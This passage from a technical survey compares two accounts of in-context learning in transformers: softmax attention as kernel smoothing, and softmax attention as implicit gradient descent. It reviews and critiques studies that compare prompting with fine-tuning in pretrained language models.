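$$\exp(x \cdot x_i) = \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2\big)\, \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i \rVert^2\big)\, \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2\big)$$

The first factor is the same for every example, so it cancels in the division. The second remains and gives extra weight to long inputs. A Gaussian smoother with $\sigma = 1$ would give the longer example, $(1, 1)$, a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.27 and predict 1.36.

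If all the keys have the same length, the extra factor cancels too and the two kernels give the same prediction. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows that when queries and keys have length one, the Gaussian's bandwidth is the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores. The trained query and key matrices also scale the scores, so training can set the bandwidth.

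### When queries and keys use different projections

A real attention layer multiplies the test input by $W_Q$ and each example by $W_K$. The similarity score becomes $\exp(x^\top M x_i)$ with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, and nothing forces $M$ to be symmetric. For instance, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

the test input $(1, 0)$ has a similarity of 2.72 to the example $(0, 1)$, but if the two swap roles the similarity is 1.

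This asymmetry matters little for a kernel smoother, which needs only positive scores to average with. The exponential makes the scores positive for any $M$. But fitting a model in a feature space requires the kernel to be a dot product of features, $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$, which doesn't change when $x$ and $x'$ swap places. An asymmetric score can't be written this way with a single feature map, so the usual theory of kernel ridge regression doesn't apply to it.

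Ren and Liu avoid the problem by applying the feature map after the projections. Their implicit model trains on the inputs $W_K x_i$, with $W_V x_i$ as labels, and then predicts the output for $W_Q x$. The exponential kernel is symmetric in these projected vectors, so the algebra works. But the model is now trained on inputs projected by $W_K$ and tested on one projected by $W_Q$. This doesn't matter for one gradient step from zero. A second step would need the model's errors at its training inputs $W_K x_i$, but a layer that projects the same tokens with $W_Q$ would compute the errors at $W_Q x_i$ instead.

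### Two heads can undo the averaging

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer with one softmax head on their linear regression problems and compared it with one step of gradient descent. The layer did worse, and tuning its learning rate and starting weights made no significant difference.

They explain the failure by approximating $\exp(s_i)$ as $1 + s_i$ for a small score $s_i$. A gradient step needs label weights proportional to $s_i$, but the softmax gives weights roughly proportional to $1 + s_i$. The extra 1 weights every label equally, so it adds roughly the average label to the prediction, regardless of the test input.

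A second head with scores $s_i'$ can remove this offset if the layer subtracts its output:

$$(1 + s_i) - (1 + s_i') = s_i - s_i'$$

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer with two softmax heads, the loss fell sharply and the layer's predictions matched those of gradient descent much more closely. Each head's key-query matrix, scaled by its value weight, had unwanted off-diagonal entries, but these had nearly opposite signs in the two heads. They largely cancelled when the scaled matrices were added, leaving an almost diagonal matrix, as the gradient-step construction requires. The layer still had trouble reaching the loss of gradient descent.

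The approximation treats the two denominators as one constant, which hides a further difference. For small scores, each softmax weight is closer to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big(1 + s_i - \bar{s}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score in the prompt. Subtracting two heads removes the 1 but leaves $-\bar{s}$. Suppose that one head multiplies the scores in the two-example problem by 0.1 and the other by −0.1, and that the layer multiplies the difference by 5. The label weights come out at 0.25 and −0.25, and the prediction is −0.5, where the ordinary gradient step gave 0.5. The two-head layer instead matches a gradient step on inputs from which someone has first subtracted their average, $(1, 0.5)$.

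*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds the same thing in trained models. Their softmax heads fall into positive, negative and dummy heads, and the first two kinds together approximate one step of "debiased" gradient descent, which uses centred inputs. This matches the plain gradient step when there are few input dimensions. Centring changes the inputs little when they average zero and the prompt is long.

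The paper contrasts this with a single head, which it describes as a nonparametric predictor, meaning that it assumes no particular form for the function. On linear problems, adding a head makes the error fall much faster as the number of examples grows. A smoother relies on examples near the test input, whereas a linear model can use all the examples to estimate the same few coefficients.

So the prediction of −0.5 is outside the range of the labels, even though each head is a smoother. Standard transformers have many heads per layer, and the argument from convex combinations doesn't apply to their combined output.

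### Gradient descent in the kernel's feature space

Even a single softmax head matches a gradient step if the implicit model is linear in the kernel's features, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. One gradient step on the squared error changes its prediction to

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\, K(x_i, x)$$

This is kernel gradient descent, also called functional gradient descent because the update can be written in terms of the function $f$ without $w$. Each step raises or lowers $f$ around each example in proportion to the current error there, and the kernel determines how far the change spreads.

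From $f = 0$, the step gives a plain kernel sum of labels. To turn that sum into softmax attention, the learning rate has to be

$$\eta(x) = \frac{n}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_j, x)}$$

which depends on the test input. In the two-example problem it is 0.54 for $(1, -1)$, 0.37 for $(1, 0)$ and 0.20 for $(1, 1)$.

Adding an example labelled 0 shows the difference. A model that starts at zero already predicts this label correctly, so the example adds nothing to the kernel sum. In a softmax, it still takes weight from the other examples. If its score is 0, adding it to the two-example prompt lowers the prediction from 1.54 to 1.21. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) meets a related problem in describing a growing store of keys and values as gradient descent on a function. Gradient descent needs arbitrarily small changes, but a new entry in a standard softmax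 can't have an arbitrarily small effect. The paper therefore gives each entry its own adjustable weight.

Ren and Liu's version of the equivalence is the most general. It requires no particular task, token format or trained weights, so it holds even for an untrained layer. But their dot-product loss has no minimum, and its gradient never changes. Two steps would double the output, to 3.08 in the two-example problem, and ten would take it to 15.4. Their formula for the loss also divides by the learning rate, so the learning rate cancels out of the step. Their version correctly rewrites the attention formula, but continuing the procedure it describes would never fit the examples.

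Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, used a proper classification loss and checked the result in trained models. For each prompt, they drew five random directions, one per class, and 100 unit-length inputs, 20 from each class. Each input's label was the class with the closest direction. Their model had a single layer with one attention head. Each token held an input and its label, and the model had to give the probability of each class for a test input.

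They prove that such a layer can take one kernel gradient step with a learning rate that adapts to the context. The proof uses a Gaussian kernel and assumes that inputs have length one and that the implicit model starts at zero. The step has only two free parameters, the kernel's width and the step's overall size.

They then searched for the best values of these two numbers and compared the resulting predictor with a trained softmax layer. With five-dimensional inputs, the two had nearly the same loss, entropy and probability for the correct class on each of 512 prompts. To find out why softmax attention did better than linear attention on this task, they compared four predictors:

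| Predictor | Width suited to the task | Learning rate adapts to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | No | No |
| Softmax attention with a fixed width | No | Yes |
| Kernel gradient step with a fixed learning rate | Yes | No |
| Softmax attention | Yes | Yes |

The kernel width mattered most, and an adaptive learning rate helped little when the width was fixed at a poorly chosen value. The kernel step with a fixed learning rate was about as accurate as full softmax attention, but its loss was higher because its predictions were less confident. The adaptive learning rate let the softmax layer make confident predictions on easy prompts while avoiding confident errors on hard ones. Linear attention could misclassify a test input that was itself one of the examples, because many moderately close examples of another class together outweighed the exact match.

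This is good evidence about what the layer computes, but it doesn't favour gradient descent over smoothing. The adaptive kernel step is the Nadaraya-Watson average of the class labels, multiplied by a constant and converted into probabilities, so a smoother with the same two numbers would match the trained layer equally well.

Most of the trained layers gave the largest weights to examples close to the test input and copied their labels, which Dragutinović and colleagues call selection. Others gave the largest weights to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels, which they call elimination. Neither account predicts elimination. A score that grows with distance makes an input less similar to itself than to its opposite, which is impossible if the score is a dot product of the inputs' features. Elimination is still attention over examples, but it isn't smoothing in the usual sense,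 and it fits kernel gradient descent only if keys and queries have different projections.

### What training teaches a single head

If one head is a smoother, training still has to set its bandwidth. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) works out the best bandwidth for tasks where the functions share a limit $L$ on how steeply they can change (the Lipschitz constant) and the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

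A wide window averages out more noise but includes labels from far away, where the function may have changed. If every function is constant, the best head weights all examples equally. If the functions change very rapidly, it should use only the nearest example. Between these extremes, Collins and colleagues proved bounds on the factor that multiplies the scores, where a larger factor means a narrower window. For $d$-dimensional inputs and piecewise-linear functions with one bend, the best factor grows at least as fast as

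$$\Big(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/(d+2)}$$

and at most as fast as its square. So the window narrows for steeper functions and longer prompts, and widens with noise. Heads that they trained on five-dimensional inputs followed the same pattern.

Their most telling experiment trained heads on one family of functions and tested them on another, and it showed that the heads had learned a window size rather than a type of function. Heads trained on linear, bent and cosine functions did about equally well on each other's tasks as long as the steepness matched. On cosine functions, a head trained on linear functions of the right steepness did well, while heads trained on cosines ten times too flat or too steep failed.

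Softmax heads can also learn which input directions to ignore. When only two of ten input dimensions affected the labels, they learned to compare inputs along those two, while linear attention learned no useful structure.

All of this matches the retrieval description, since training sets the measure of similarity and the head then averages labels at test time without fitting anything. But Collins and colleagues studied a single head whose value matrix they had fixed so that the head's output was an average of the labels. They proved which smoother is best, but their theorems don't establish whether a model with more freedom would smooth at all. They also proved that linear attention's error on the bent functions stays proportional to $L^2$ however long the prompt is. This is partly because linear attention always predicts a linear function of the test input, and such a function can't have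 a bend or a constant offset.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, looked for smoothing in a larger model. They first proved that a transformer with five attention layers can compute a Gaussian smoother exactly. The early layers calculate the distance from the test input to each example, and a softmax in the last layer turns the distances into weights. They then trained transformers on 50,000 smooth functions on the surface of a sphere and compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel on 5,000 test prompts:

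| Context examples | Mean correlation | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

This correlation, which Shen and colleagues call strong, is weaker evidence than it looks. With four examples, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.86, as the p-value shows, and the correlation was negative in about 8% of those prompts. With 32 examples, chance is a less likely explanation, but a correlation of 0.67 means the kernel accounts for less than half the variation in the scores. Any score that falls with distance would also correlate with a Gaussian. Attention scores in the last layer show how the model combines its values, but not whether those values are still the original labels or something earlier layers computed from them.

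### Long prompts make softmax attention linear

Softmax attention predicts a weighted average of the labels in the prompt, so its prediction cannot exceed the largest label. It can still match linear attention on long Gaussian prompts, even for predictions well above a typical label, because a long enough prompt contains extreme examples. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label equals its input. For a test input of 3 and a long enough prompt, the softmax weights shift the average input from 0 to 3, so the prediction is 3. But only about one example in 740 is above 3. A prompt of 100 examples will usually contain none, and the prediction then falls below 3.

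*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* proves how fast the gap closes. For a prompt of length $\ell$ and inputs of spread $\sigma$, the expected squared difference between the layer's output and its infinite-prompt limit is at most

$$c_1\, \sigma^6\, \frac{\ln \ell}{\ell^{\,c_2/\sigma^2}}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the attention matrices. Because $\sigma^2$ appears in the exponent, a wide spread can make convergence very slow. The exponential then lets a few rare examples dominate the sum, and the prompt has to be long enough to contain them in the right proportions.

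The bound holds for many input distributions, but the limit is linear only for Gaussian ones. If the inputs in the last example were always +1 or −1, an infinitely long prompt would give $\tanh(x)$, which never exceeds 1, instead of $x$. The values also need to have no constant offset. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) shows that softmax attention passes such an offset on to the prediction, while linear attention averages it away.

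The result extends to training. On linear regression problems with Gaussian inputs, a softmax layer trained on long enough prompts gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error. In experiments with five-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, softmax and linear attention became more alike in their outputs, gradients and trained weights as prompts got longer. Linear attention had lower error at every length tested, but the gap shrank with length. On classification and nonlinear functions, softmax attention did better. Since the ranking depends on whether the task is linear, neither result shows that the kernel or the gradient descent description is right in general.

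### Smoothing and fitting with the same kernel

The exponential kernel changes the measure of similarity. Whether a model averages labels or fits a function is a separate matter, as the two-example problem shows:

| Kernel | One step or average | Full fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.5 | −1 |
| Exponential | 1.54 | 0.26 |

The full fit is kernel ridge regression with a penalty close to zero. With the exponential kernel, its label weights are 1.37 and −0.37, so it can predict values outside the range of the labels, as least squares does. It doesn't reach −1 because its features include curved functions, and the simplest combination of them that fits both examples isn't a straight line.

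A deep softmax transformer can compute this kind of fit. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, start from the equations $(\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)\alpha = y$, which define the coefficients of kernel ridge regression, and solve them step by step:

$$\alpha \;\longrightarrow\; \alpha + \eta\, D^{-1}\big(y - (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)\,\alpha\big)$$

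where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $\mathbf{K}$. Each example's token stores its own coefficient. Softmax attention multiplies the coefficients by $D^{-1}\mathbf{K}$, the table of similarities with each row scaled to sum to one. An MLP then compares the result with the label and adjusts the coefficient, using an extra blank token to recover the softmax's denominator. In this construction the denominator is a help. It keeps a single step size stable for prompts of different lengths, although it doesn't make the method converge any faster.

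Yan and colleagues also trained ordinary GPT-2-style transformers on random smooth functions for which kernel ridge regression is the best possible method. They froze each model and fitted a linear read-out to every layer. With increasing depth, the error and the label weights moved closer to those of exact kernel ridge regression. Read-outs from untrained transformers showed no such match, and the trained models matched the kernel that had generated the data better than they matched other kernels. However, Yan and colleagues couldn't tell which method the transformers used to solve the regression equations. They compared the layers with five standard methods, and all five fitted the late layers about equally well because they converge to the same answer.

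These models use softmax attention in every layer, as did the 12-layer transformers of Garg and colleagues that nearly matched least squares. The softmax therefore settles the question in favour of the kernel reading only for a single head, where the formula allows only averaging. In deeper models, it provides a richer feature space under either description, and we still have to examine the label weights to tell whether the model is smoothing or fitting.

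## Do pretrained language models perform gradient descent on their prompts?

Nobody has shown that pretrained language models perform gradient descent on their prompts. The best-known evidence in favour came from comparing prompting with fine-tuning. Other researchers weakened much of this evidence by running the same comparison on untrained models. The evidence against rules out a few exact versions of gradient descent, but it has little bearing on the version found in transformers trained on regression.

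### Three different claims

The sentence "transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean three different things, and writers sometimes cite evidence for one as support for another.

A transformer can take gradient steps on a small implicit model, given the right weights. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this by constructing such weights, and transformers with a single linear layer learn them when trained on regression tasks.

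The implicit-model claim is that ordinary language models, trained only to predict the next word of text, do the same when they read examples.

The fine-tuning claim is that context examples change a language model's behaviour in the way that fine-tuning it on those examples would. The gradient here is taken over the language model's own billions of weights, and the claim doesn't require an implicit model inside it. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) calls this the strong correspondence and points out that this gradient has little in common with that of a small linear model. The linear model's gradient is a short formula made of errors and inputs, while the language model's gradient involves every layer.

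*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) stresses that the possibility claim is far from the other two. (This is a different Shen from the one whose group trained transformers on functions on a sphere.) Regression-trained transformers are tested on the same kind of prompt they were trained on. Language models learn from ordinary text, which rarely looks like the prompts used to test them, and in-context learning appears as a by-product.

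### Is a prompt a form of fine-tuning?

The fine-tuning claim comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, who began with the dual form, the result that a linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to attention over its training history. They ran it in reverse. Remove the softmax and the scaling from an attention head, and its output for a query $q$ splits into two sums, one over the tokens $x_j$ of the test input and one over the tokens $x'_i$ of the context examples:

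$$\Big[\underbrace{\sum_j (W_V x_j)(W_K x_j)^\top}_{W_{\text{zero-shot}}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top}_{\Delta W}\Big]\, q$$

With no examples in the prompt, only the first matrix remains, so the examples act like a weight update $\Delta W$. Dai and colleagues call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients" because they correspond to the error signals in the dual form.

The algebra is correct, but it contains no loss function. In the dual form, the error signals come from differentiating a loss. Here the values produced by $W_V$ take their place, and nothing in the derivation makes the update reduce an error. The same formula would hold for a model with random weights or a prompt without labels. The "initial weights" are also odd, since the model computes them from the test input and they change with every new input.

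The claim therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text-classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. To make the two procedures comparable, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, used the same text template, and took one step per example in the order of the prompt.

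They then compared the two in four ways:

| Measure | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention scores within the test input | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank agreement in attention to the examples' tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

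The similarities in the two middle rows are cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The high percentages in the top row are weak evidence that prompting works like fine-tuning, because prompting was so much more accurate. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in the prompt. Prompting must therefore have corrected at least 75% of the mistakes the model made without examples, so it would have made most of fine-tuning's corrections even if the two procedures were unrelated. On this dataset it made 92% of them. Prompting also beat fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, which is some evidence against the idea that they are the same process.

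For the bottom row, Dai and colleagues could not measure the fine-tuned model's attention to the examples, because the examples are no longer in the prompt. As a substitute, they used dot products between the test token's query and the queries that the examples' tokens had produced during fine-tuning.

They also tried to use the analogy to improve the architecture. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, so they added a running average of past values to the attention output. In models with 350 million weights, average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count this as support for the gradient-descent reading. But the gain has a simpler explanation, because the running average also gives recent tokens more weight, which, as they note, earlier work had found helpful in language modelling.

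Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removing the softmax is a simplification, and that standard attention may work in a more complicated way.

### The untrained control

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found two faults in the measurements.

One concerns attention outputs. Dai and colleagues scaled each output vector to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output. Deutch and colleagues proved that this step can create similarity out of nothing. Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, and let prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. In a space with many dimensions, the three vectors are nearly at right angles, so $z + r$ and $z + r'$ are each twice as long as $z$. After scaling and subtracting, the two changes are

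$$\frac{z + r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r - z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

Both now contain $-z$, so their cosine is $\lVert z\rVert^2 / (2\lVert z\rVert)^2 = 1/4$, which is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported.

The effect is smaller when the changes are smaller. The same calculation gives about 0.15 when the random vectors are as long as $z$, and about 0.002 when they are a tenth as long. So the proof shows that the measure is unreliable, but not how much of the original score was spurious. Deutch and colleagues recomputed the similarity without the scaling to estimate this, and the average over the six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

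The other fault is that Dai and colleagues compared the attention scores themselves, which are similar to begin with because both procedures start from the same model. Deutch and colleagues instead compared the changes in the scores.

They then repeated all the tests on a model with random weights. Such a model cannot learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning cannot come from in-context learning.

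| Similarity of changes | SST-2 | SST-5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, untrained model | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model's similarity scores were as high as the trained model's or higher on every dataset except CB, which is small and gave unstable results. A hybrid that kept only the trained embeddings and normalisation layers scored higher than the fully trained model on four of the five datasets. Feeding the same examples through the same architecture seems to be enough to produce similarities of this size.

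Deutch and colleagues summarise their result by saying that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. That is true of the attention outputs but not the attention scores, where the trained model was clearly ahead on SST-5 and Subj and somewhat ahead on SST-2. Some part of the trained model's attention does shift in the same direction as it does under fine-tuning. The control removes most of the evidence for the fine-tuning claim but doesn't disprove it. These measures could miss a real resemblance, for instance if only some layers took part.

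### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also argue against the fine-tuning claim without relying on measurements. In a model with 24 layers, adding examples to the prompt can change layer 5's output only through what layers 1 to 4 have computed. Fine-tuning updates layer 5 based on the error in the final prediction, which training passes back through layers 24 to 6. But a forward pass reaches layer 5 before layers 6 to 24 have run. They call this constraint layer causality.

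The constraint applies to any standard transformer, whatever its size or training. A transformer therefore can't use its prompt to compute the ordinary fine-tuning gradient layer by layer, unless its early layers contain some model of what the later layers will do. This is possible, and Deutch and colleagues mention a construction by Panigrahi and others in which a transformer runs the training computation of a smaller transformer inside its own forward pass. However, they know of no sign that real language models do this.

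They then looked for a kind of gradient descent that satisfies the constraint. In their layer-causal version, each layer's output is passed through the model's final read-out to predict the next token. The error in that prediction produces a gradient for that layer, which the algorithm does not propagate to other layers. This relies on earlier findings that a language model's intermediate layers often contain a usable approximation of its final prediction.

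This version resembled prompting more closely. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. Both similarities rose on every dataset except AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, where both fell.

That is an improvement, but the similarity is still low. A cosine of 0.167 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. The layer-causal method also produces much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that this explains the improvement. They used ordinary gradient descent for their untrained models, so the comparison doesn't show whether models with random weights would have improved just as much with the layer-causal version.

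Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view through theory in *In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm*. They show that a single attention layer without the softmax is equivalent to one gradient step on a particular dataset, and that in-context learning in a stack of layers resembles training each layer greedily. The single-layer result holds for any weights, including those of an untrained model, so it can't explain why only trained models learn from prompts.

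The implicit-model claim is compatible with layer causality. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer works on errors that earlier layers have already written into the tokens, so no information has to pass from later layers to earlier ones.

### Do the weights of language models fit the construction?

Shen and colleagues checked whether real weights could match that construction. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices to be zero, and about 75% of those in its value matrix. Shen and colleagues counted the entries below a small threshold in the model's actual matrices and found far fewer.

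This argument is weak, because the zeros depend on how the construction lays out its numbers. It puts inputs in some slots of the token and labels in others. A trained model has no reason to line up its information with individual slots. Take the matrix that keeps the first of two entries and blanks the second. Three quarters of it is zero. If the model stores the same information along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the matrix that does the same job is

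$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has no zeros at all. Counting zeros therefore tests one particular layout and not the algorithm.

Shen and colleagues also ask how a model could arrive at the learning rate $\eta/n$, which depends on the number of examples and becomes infinite when there are none. This is a fair objection to the construction as written, but the linear layers that others trained on regression ended up with a fixed learning rate, and softmax attention already divides by a sum over the tokens.

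For their last point about weights, Shen and colleagues compared versions of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, saved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. The weights kept changing over that period, while the ability to learn from prompts stayed about the same. They conclude that a proof of equivalence would have to cover a whole family of suitable weight settings rather than a single one. They are right, but the construction already belongs to such a family, since only certain products of its matrices affect the output.

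### What does order sensitivity rule out?

If in-context learning is equivalent to an algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both equally. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order doesn't affect the result. Language models, however, are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Shen and colleagues therefore conclude that in-context learning is not full-batch gradient descent, either on the whole model or on an implicit one.

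They measured sensitivity to example order with LLaMA-7B on AGNews. They gave the model 8 examples in 10 of the 40,320 possible orders, computed how much the probability of each word in the vocabulary varied between orders, and added up the variation. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning was, even when they replaced full-batch gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can process the examples in small batches and so can depend on order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

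The conclusion about full-batch descent is sound, but Dai and colleagues never proposed full-batch descent in their fine-tuning claim. Deutch and colleagues defend them by pointing out that the fine-tuning went through the examples one at a time.

The comparison with stochastic gradient descent doesn't settle the matter, because of how long the training ran. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the examples and measured the result every 20 passes. Repetition washes out the effect of order. In the two-example problem, take one gradient step per example, on that example's squared error, with a learning rate of 0.5:

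| Passes over the examples | Prediction, $(1,0)$ first | Prediction, $(1,1)$ first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 | −0.994 | −0.997 | 0.003 |

The order makes a large difference after one pass but hardly any after 20, when both versions have nearly reached the least-squares answer of −1. Shen and colleagues themselves observed that fine-tuning became less sensitive to order as training went on. A single pass is the better comparison for a model that reads its prompt once.

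For the implicit-model claim, even full-batch descent is less clearly ruled out. In a language model, each token draws only on the tokens before it, and the model has information about position, so the vector that represents an example depends on what came earlier in the prompt. If a later layer ran perfect full-batch gradient descent on these vectors, reordering the examples would still change the vectors and therefore the answer, even though the algorithm itself ignores order.

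The argument also has no bearing on which description is better. A Nadaraya-Watson smoother sums over its examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. Order sensitivity is therefore equally strong evidence against pure kernel smoothing and full-batch gradient descent.

### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues then compared the predictions of prompted and fine-tuned models. They used LLaMA-7B on four datasets (AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another) with 1, 2, 4 or 8 examples. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens two models shared. This measure picks up differences that accuracy misses, since two models can choose the same answer but differ in which other tokens they consider likely.

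Prompting and fine-tuning shared fewer of their top ten tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. Prompting was also more accurate on most datasets, and its accuracy improved faster with more examples. With 8 examples, the fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.36 to 0.49 across the four datasets. It needed 512 examples to reach 0.65 to 0.75, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

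This is good evidence that prompting doesn't have the same effect as fine-tuning a model to convergence on a handful of examples. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent in general. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, at different learning rates and stages of training, most pairs also had few top tokens in common. Since two models fine-tuned by gradient descent can differ this much, a low overlap with prompting can't show that prompting works differently from gradient descent.

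To test the implicit-model claim, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, chosen from the middle of the network or from its last four layers. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting remained. But training one of the transformer's matrices to predict the next token is different from training an implicit model, which, if it exists, would be a small predictor with its own loss, such as squared error on the transformer's internal features. Shen and colleagues say that searching all the possible sub-models is computationally infeasible, and they conclude that the equivalence has not been refuted and remains an open hypothesis.

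They also concede that the claim they tested may be too strong. The claim was that in-context learning equals gradient descent for every pretrained model and every task, so a single counterexample refutes it. Their results don't rule out a version restricted to certain tasks or certain numbers of examples.

### Tests since 2025

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) describes the equivalence as still under debate. Later experiments have mostly studied it in new ways instead of repeating the old comparisons.

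The most interesting evidence in favour comes from linguistics. In *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025) used structural priming, the tendency of speakers to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. For example, people who have just heard "Alice gave a book to Bob" rather than "Alice gave Bob a book" are more likely to use that structure themselves. Priming is stronger when the structure is unexpected, which psycholinguists call the inverse frequency effect. "Give" usually appears in the "gave Bob a book" form, so "gave a book to Bob" has a larger influence on the next sentence.

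Gradient descent predicts this effect because a larger error produces a larger update, whereas a mechanism that only keeps recent structures active for a while does not predict it. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the effect as a test for learning from errors. They built 92,400 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence shared no words with the first. They then measured how the first sentence affected the probability of the second, both when they fine-tuned the model on the first sentence and when they placed it in the prompt. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and GPT-3.

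Fine-tuned models clearly showed the inverse frequency effect, as expected. Prompted models showed it to varying degrees, and the effect was stronger in larger models. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) had separately found a verb-dependent inverse frequency effect in language models.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven in this case, which is a weaker claim than that it is gradient descent. Even that claim assumes that nothing else produces the effect, but Bayesian inference does. Suppose the text comes, with equal probability, from an ordinary writer or from one who favors the "to Bob" form. With "give", the ordinary writer uses that form 10% of the time and the other writer 50%. With another verb, the figures are 90% and 99%. Seeing the form with "give" raises the probability of the writer who favors it from 50%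 to 83%, while seeing it with the other verb raises that probability only to 52%. The more surprising sentence has the larger effect, and the calculation involves no gradient. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), a study of verb bias in language models, adds that short-lived activation and learning from errors could both contribute.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) compared prompting with a single gradient step in newer models, including Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3. Each prompt contained eight of the model's own answers to one question, with a score for each, instead of inputs with labels. The matching training method is REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning that makes an answer more probable in proportion to its score.

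They measured how much the probability of each of the eight answers changed when the scored answers were in the prompt, and how much it changed after one REINFORCE step on the same answers. The cosine similarity between the two lists of changes was above 0.45 for every model and task. Shuffling the scores removed the relation between an answer's score and its change in probability, so the models were using the scores.

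The cosine of 0.45 can't be compared with the much lower averages that the older studies found for changes in attention outputs, because those studies compared long vectors inside the model and this one compares eight output probabilities. Any mechanism that favours high-scoring answers would move these probabilities in roughly the same direction as REINFORCE, even if it worked differently. Kaneko and Baldwin call the relation a structural analogy and don't claim that pretrained models use the weights in their proof.

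In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) tested whether language models classify text more like logistic regression, their chosen method based on gradient descent, or more like a vote among the nearest examples. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B the same examples as the two classifiers and measured how often the models' predictions agreed with each classifier's, after correcting for chance. On average, the models agreed slightly more with the vote.

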